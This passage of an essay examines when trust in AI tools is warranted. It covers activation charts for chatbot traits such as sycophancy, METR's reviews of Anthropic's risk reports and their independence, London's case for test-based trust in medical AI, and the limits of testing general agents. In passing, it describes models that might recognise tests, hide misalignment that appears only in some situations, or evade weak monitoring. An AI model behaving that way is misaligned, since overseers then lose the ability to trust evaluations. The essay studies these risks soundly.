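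Even the effect on trust is doubtful. The chart group already reported somewhat higher trust before seeing the chart, though that difference could easily be due to chance, and trust didn't grow significantly more in one group than in the other (*p* = .437). The researchers also compared three other ratings after the chat. If all four ratings were independent and the chart had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of a difference this significant in at least one of them.

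Before seeing the chart, all 80 participants guessed how strongly their prompts would produce each trait. On average they misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, expecting more empathy and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people need such tools. But they compared the guesses with activation scores, which were more extreme for shorter prompts than for longer ones with the same meaning. Someone who wrote a long, warm prompt could therefore appear to overestimate her chatbot's empathy even if it was exactly as warm as she expected. Participants' guesses did rise and fall with the scores on every trait, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of each trait.

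Participants guessed only once, so the experiment can't show whether the chart made anyone's guesses more accurate. Its other results resemble those for ordinary explanations, which people also found helpful when their decisions were no better. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable support chatbot.

The result for sycophancy is more worrying. The chart showed many participants somewhat more sycophancy than they had expected, yet they didn't revise their prompts more than the other group or trust their chatbots less. A follow-up could apply the test for warranted trust directly by showing some participants a chart computed from someone else's prompt. If the wrong chart raised trust as much as the right one, that trust would not depend on the activations.

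A display of activations can be more useful when it includes a statement that users can check. Karny and colleagues cite an earlier dashboard that showed people what a chatbot's activations indicated about their own demographics, and let them change it. Users know their own age, so they can tell when the dashboard gets it wrong. Similarly, a loan officer could check "the model represents this applicant as self-employed" against the application form. But she can't check "postcode had almost no influence", so she has to trust whoever built and tested the display, as she would trust an expert's report.

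### When an expert's word is enough

A loan officer who has never seen a model's activations can still have warranted trust in a tool, just as a passenger can in an aircraft that engineers have inspected. The expert she relies on must use methods that would find a problem if one existed, have access to the version of the model that the bank currently uses, and be independent enough to report bad news. These conditions matter because the expert's report is evidence only if it would have been different had the model been worse.

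A clean report is weaker evidence if the bank controls which reports reach the officer, even when every specialist is competent and honest. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance the bank's model uses a proxy for ethnicity. A clean report from a specialist who would catch nine proxies in ten, and never raises a false alarm, lowers that chance to about 1%. But suppose the bank can suppress an unwelcome report and hire another such specialist, up to five in total. If the specialists err independently, a model with a proxy has a 41% chance of getting at least one clean report. An officer who sees only a clean report should then put the chance of a proxy at over 4%.

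News of a fault can also fail to reach an officer. She might hear about it only if the specialist tells the software company, the company tells the bank and the bank tells its staff. If each of the three passes on such news 90% of the time, it reaches her only 73% of the time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its models several times, so it is a good case for these conditions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations.

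In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They were mostly judging Anthropic's account of its evidence, so a reader of the review relies on Anthropic as well as METR. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

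The formal terms protected the review's independence poorly, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. Readers know this because METR disclosed the terms, which partly addresses the problem of the suppressed reports.

METR has also shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, it reviewed the section of an earlier risk report on AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

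An evaluator willing to report a problem may still fail to find it, and METR wasn't confident that the methods behind the October assessment would detect a higher risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that this is hard for any evaluator because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Even a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. METR therefore has to work out what would count as good evidence while looking for it, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards.

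METR agreed mainly because it judged that the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, so a more capable successor would need a new assessment. That judgment about capability depends little on mechanistic evidence, since researchers mostly measure capabilities by giving models tasks. METR's review therefore gives a non-expert some reason to think the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but much less reason to think they were aligned.

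Evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe gives a loan officer almost no reason to trust a lending tool built on it, because the model can still misjudge loan applications.

### More access, less published evidence

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, writes that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems from October almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

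The results appeared in November. After seeing extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers could see little of the evidence behind the wider investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's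 judgement as well as its honesty. In the October review, METR saw much less evidence, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an earlier incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Few loan officers would read such evidence, but they would benefit if other scientists did. Unlike a company's employees, those scientists don't profit from faster AI development, and they could expose an evaluator who was careless or too friendly to the company.

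Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR for conflicts of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

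The social ties don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't just say whatever Anthropic wants. A more serious objection is that METR has no secure authority to review models. Warranted trust requires that someone would look again if the model got worse, and an evaluator who works by invitation can't promise that. The reviews can be good evidence about the models METR has examined without giving anyone reason to expect that the next one will get the same scrutiny.

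### Relying on tests without knowing the mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shows how people can reasonably trust something they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because patients got better, and careful trials can establish that without any theory of why.

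London thinks that people who demand explanations from medical AI mistakenly picture an expert like a structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand loads and materials well. Medical knowledge is far patchier, and plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths.

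If doctors choose a less accurate tool because they can understand it, more diagnoses will be missed and patients will be harmed. London accepts that something could outweigh this harm, but wants evidence that it does.

London's demanding alternative would have regulators approve an AI tool only for specific tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings to find where it fails, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. These requirements overlap with Shneiderman's testing and audit trails, but they don't include an explanation for each output.

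Trials that measure patients' health also test how doctors respond to the tool. A slightly less accurate tool that doctors use well may help patients more than an accurate one they ignore or misread. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments on ordinary explanations give little reason to assume that gain in accuracy, but a trial could test for it by comparing the same tool with and without explanations. Helping clinicians justify their decisions is a mixed benefit if the explanation isn't faithful.

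A well-known pneumonia model is a harder case for London. The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. That was true of the hospital records, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. That is right, but someone has to notice that the questions differ. A test on past records would have shown that the model was accurate, and a trial that let it decide admissions would have revealed the danger by harming patients. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed its odd treatment of asthma before anyone was hurt. Reading a model can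 therefore help people decide which trial to run and whether to run it.

### Narrow tools and general agents

London's approach works well for a tool that reports whether a patient has diabetic eye disease, based on a photograph of the retina. Developers can collect photographs like those the tool will be used on, and specialists can establish the right answers. If the tool finds 900 of 1,000 known cases, its true detection rate is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. The tool can answer only yes or no, and a doctor decides what to do with the answer.

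The tool may still depend on a shortcut, such as a mark left by one hospital's camera. An internal examination might reveal this, but testing the tool at a second hospital would be a more direct check and would also catch shortcuts that nobody had thought of. Requiring mechanistic evidence before the tool can be used seems unreasonable here, especially if it delays a tool that would find more disease. Unlike aspirin, though, a model can change after approval, and each retrained version needs a new trial.

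This reasoning doesn't extend to every medical black box. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against those that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Much depends on whether a person decides how to act on the output before it affects the patient.

A general agent is an AI system that can browse the web, write software and run it. Testers can't collect a representative sample of its future tasks, because users will keep inventing new ones. They also need far more tests to detect rare disasters than common errors. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that disasters occur less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million runs without a disaster, and the result would hold only for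 tasks like those they tested.

Unlike a drug, an agent might recognise that it is being tested, which would also make three million clean runs much weaker evidence. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations, along with misalignment that appears only in certain situations and may be harder to find than the company expects. It adds that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Each of these would make past tests a poorer guide to future behaviour.

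Demanding internal evidence is therefore most reasonable for general agents, especially those that will meet situations unlike their tests, might recognise the tests, and could do irreversible harm before anyone learned from the mistake. But researchers understand these models least, and their methods may miss a harmful process even in much smaller ones, so the evidence may not exist.

An organisation can limit what the agent is allowed to do. London's rule that a tool should be used only for tasks it has passed tests on also applies to general models. If a bank lets a general model only score standard forms, it can test the model almost like a narrow tool. If the bank later lets the same model search the web for information about applicants and email them its decisions, those tests no longer cover most of what can go wrong. The loan officer then has much less reason to trust the model, even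 though its weights haven't changed.
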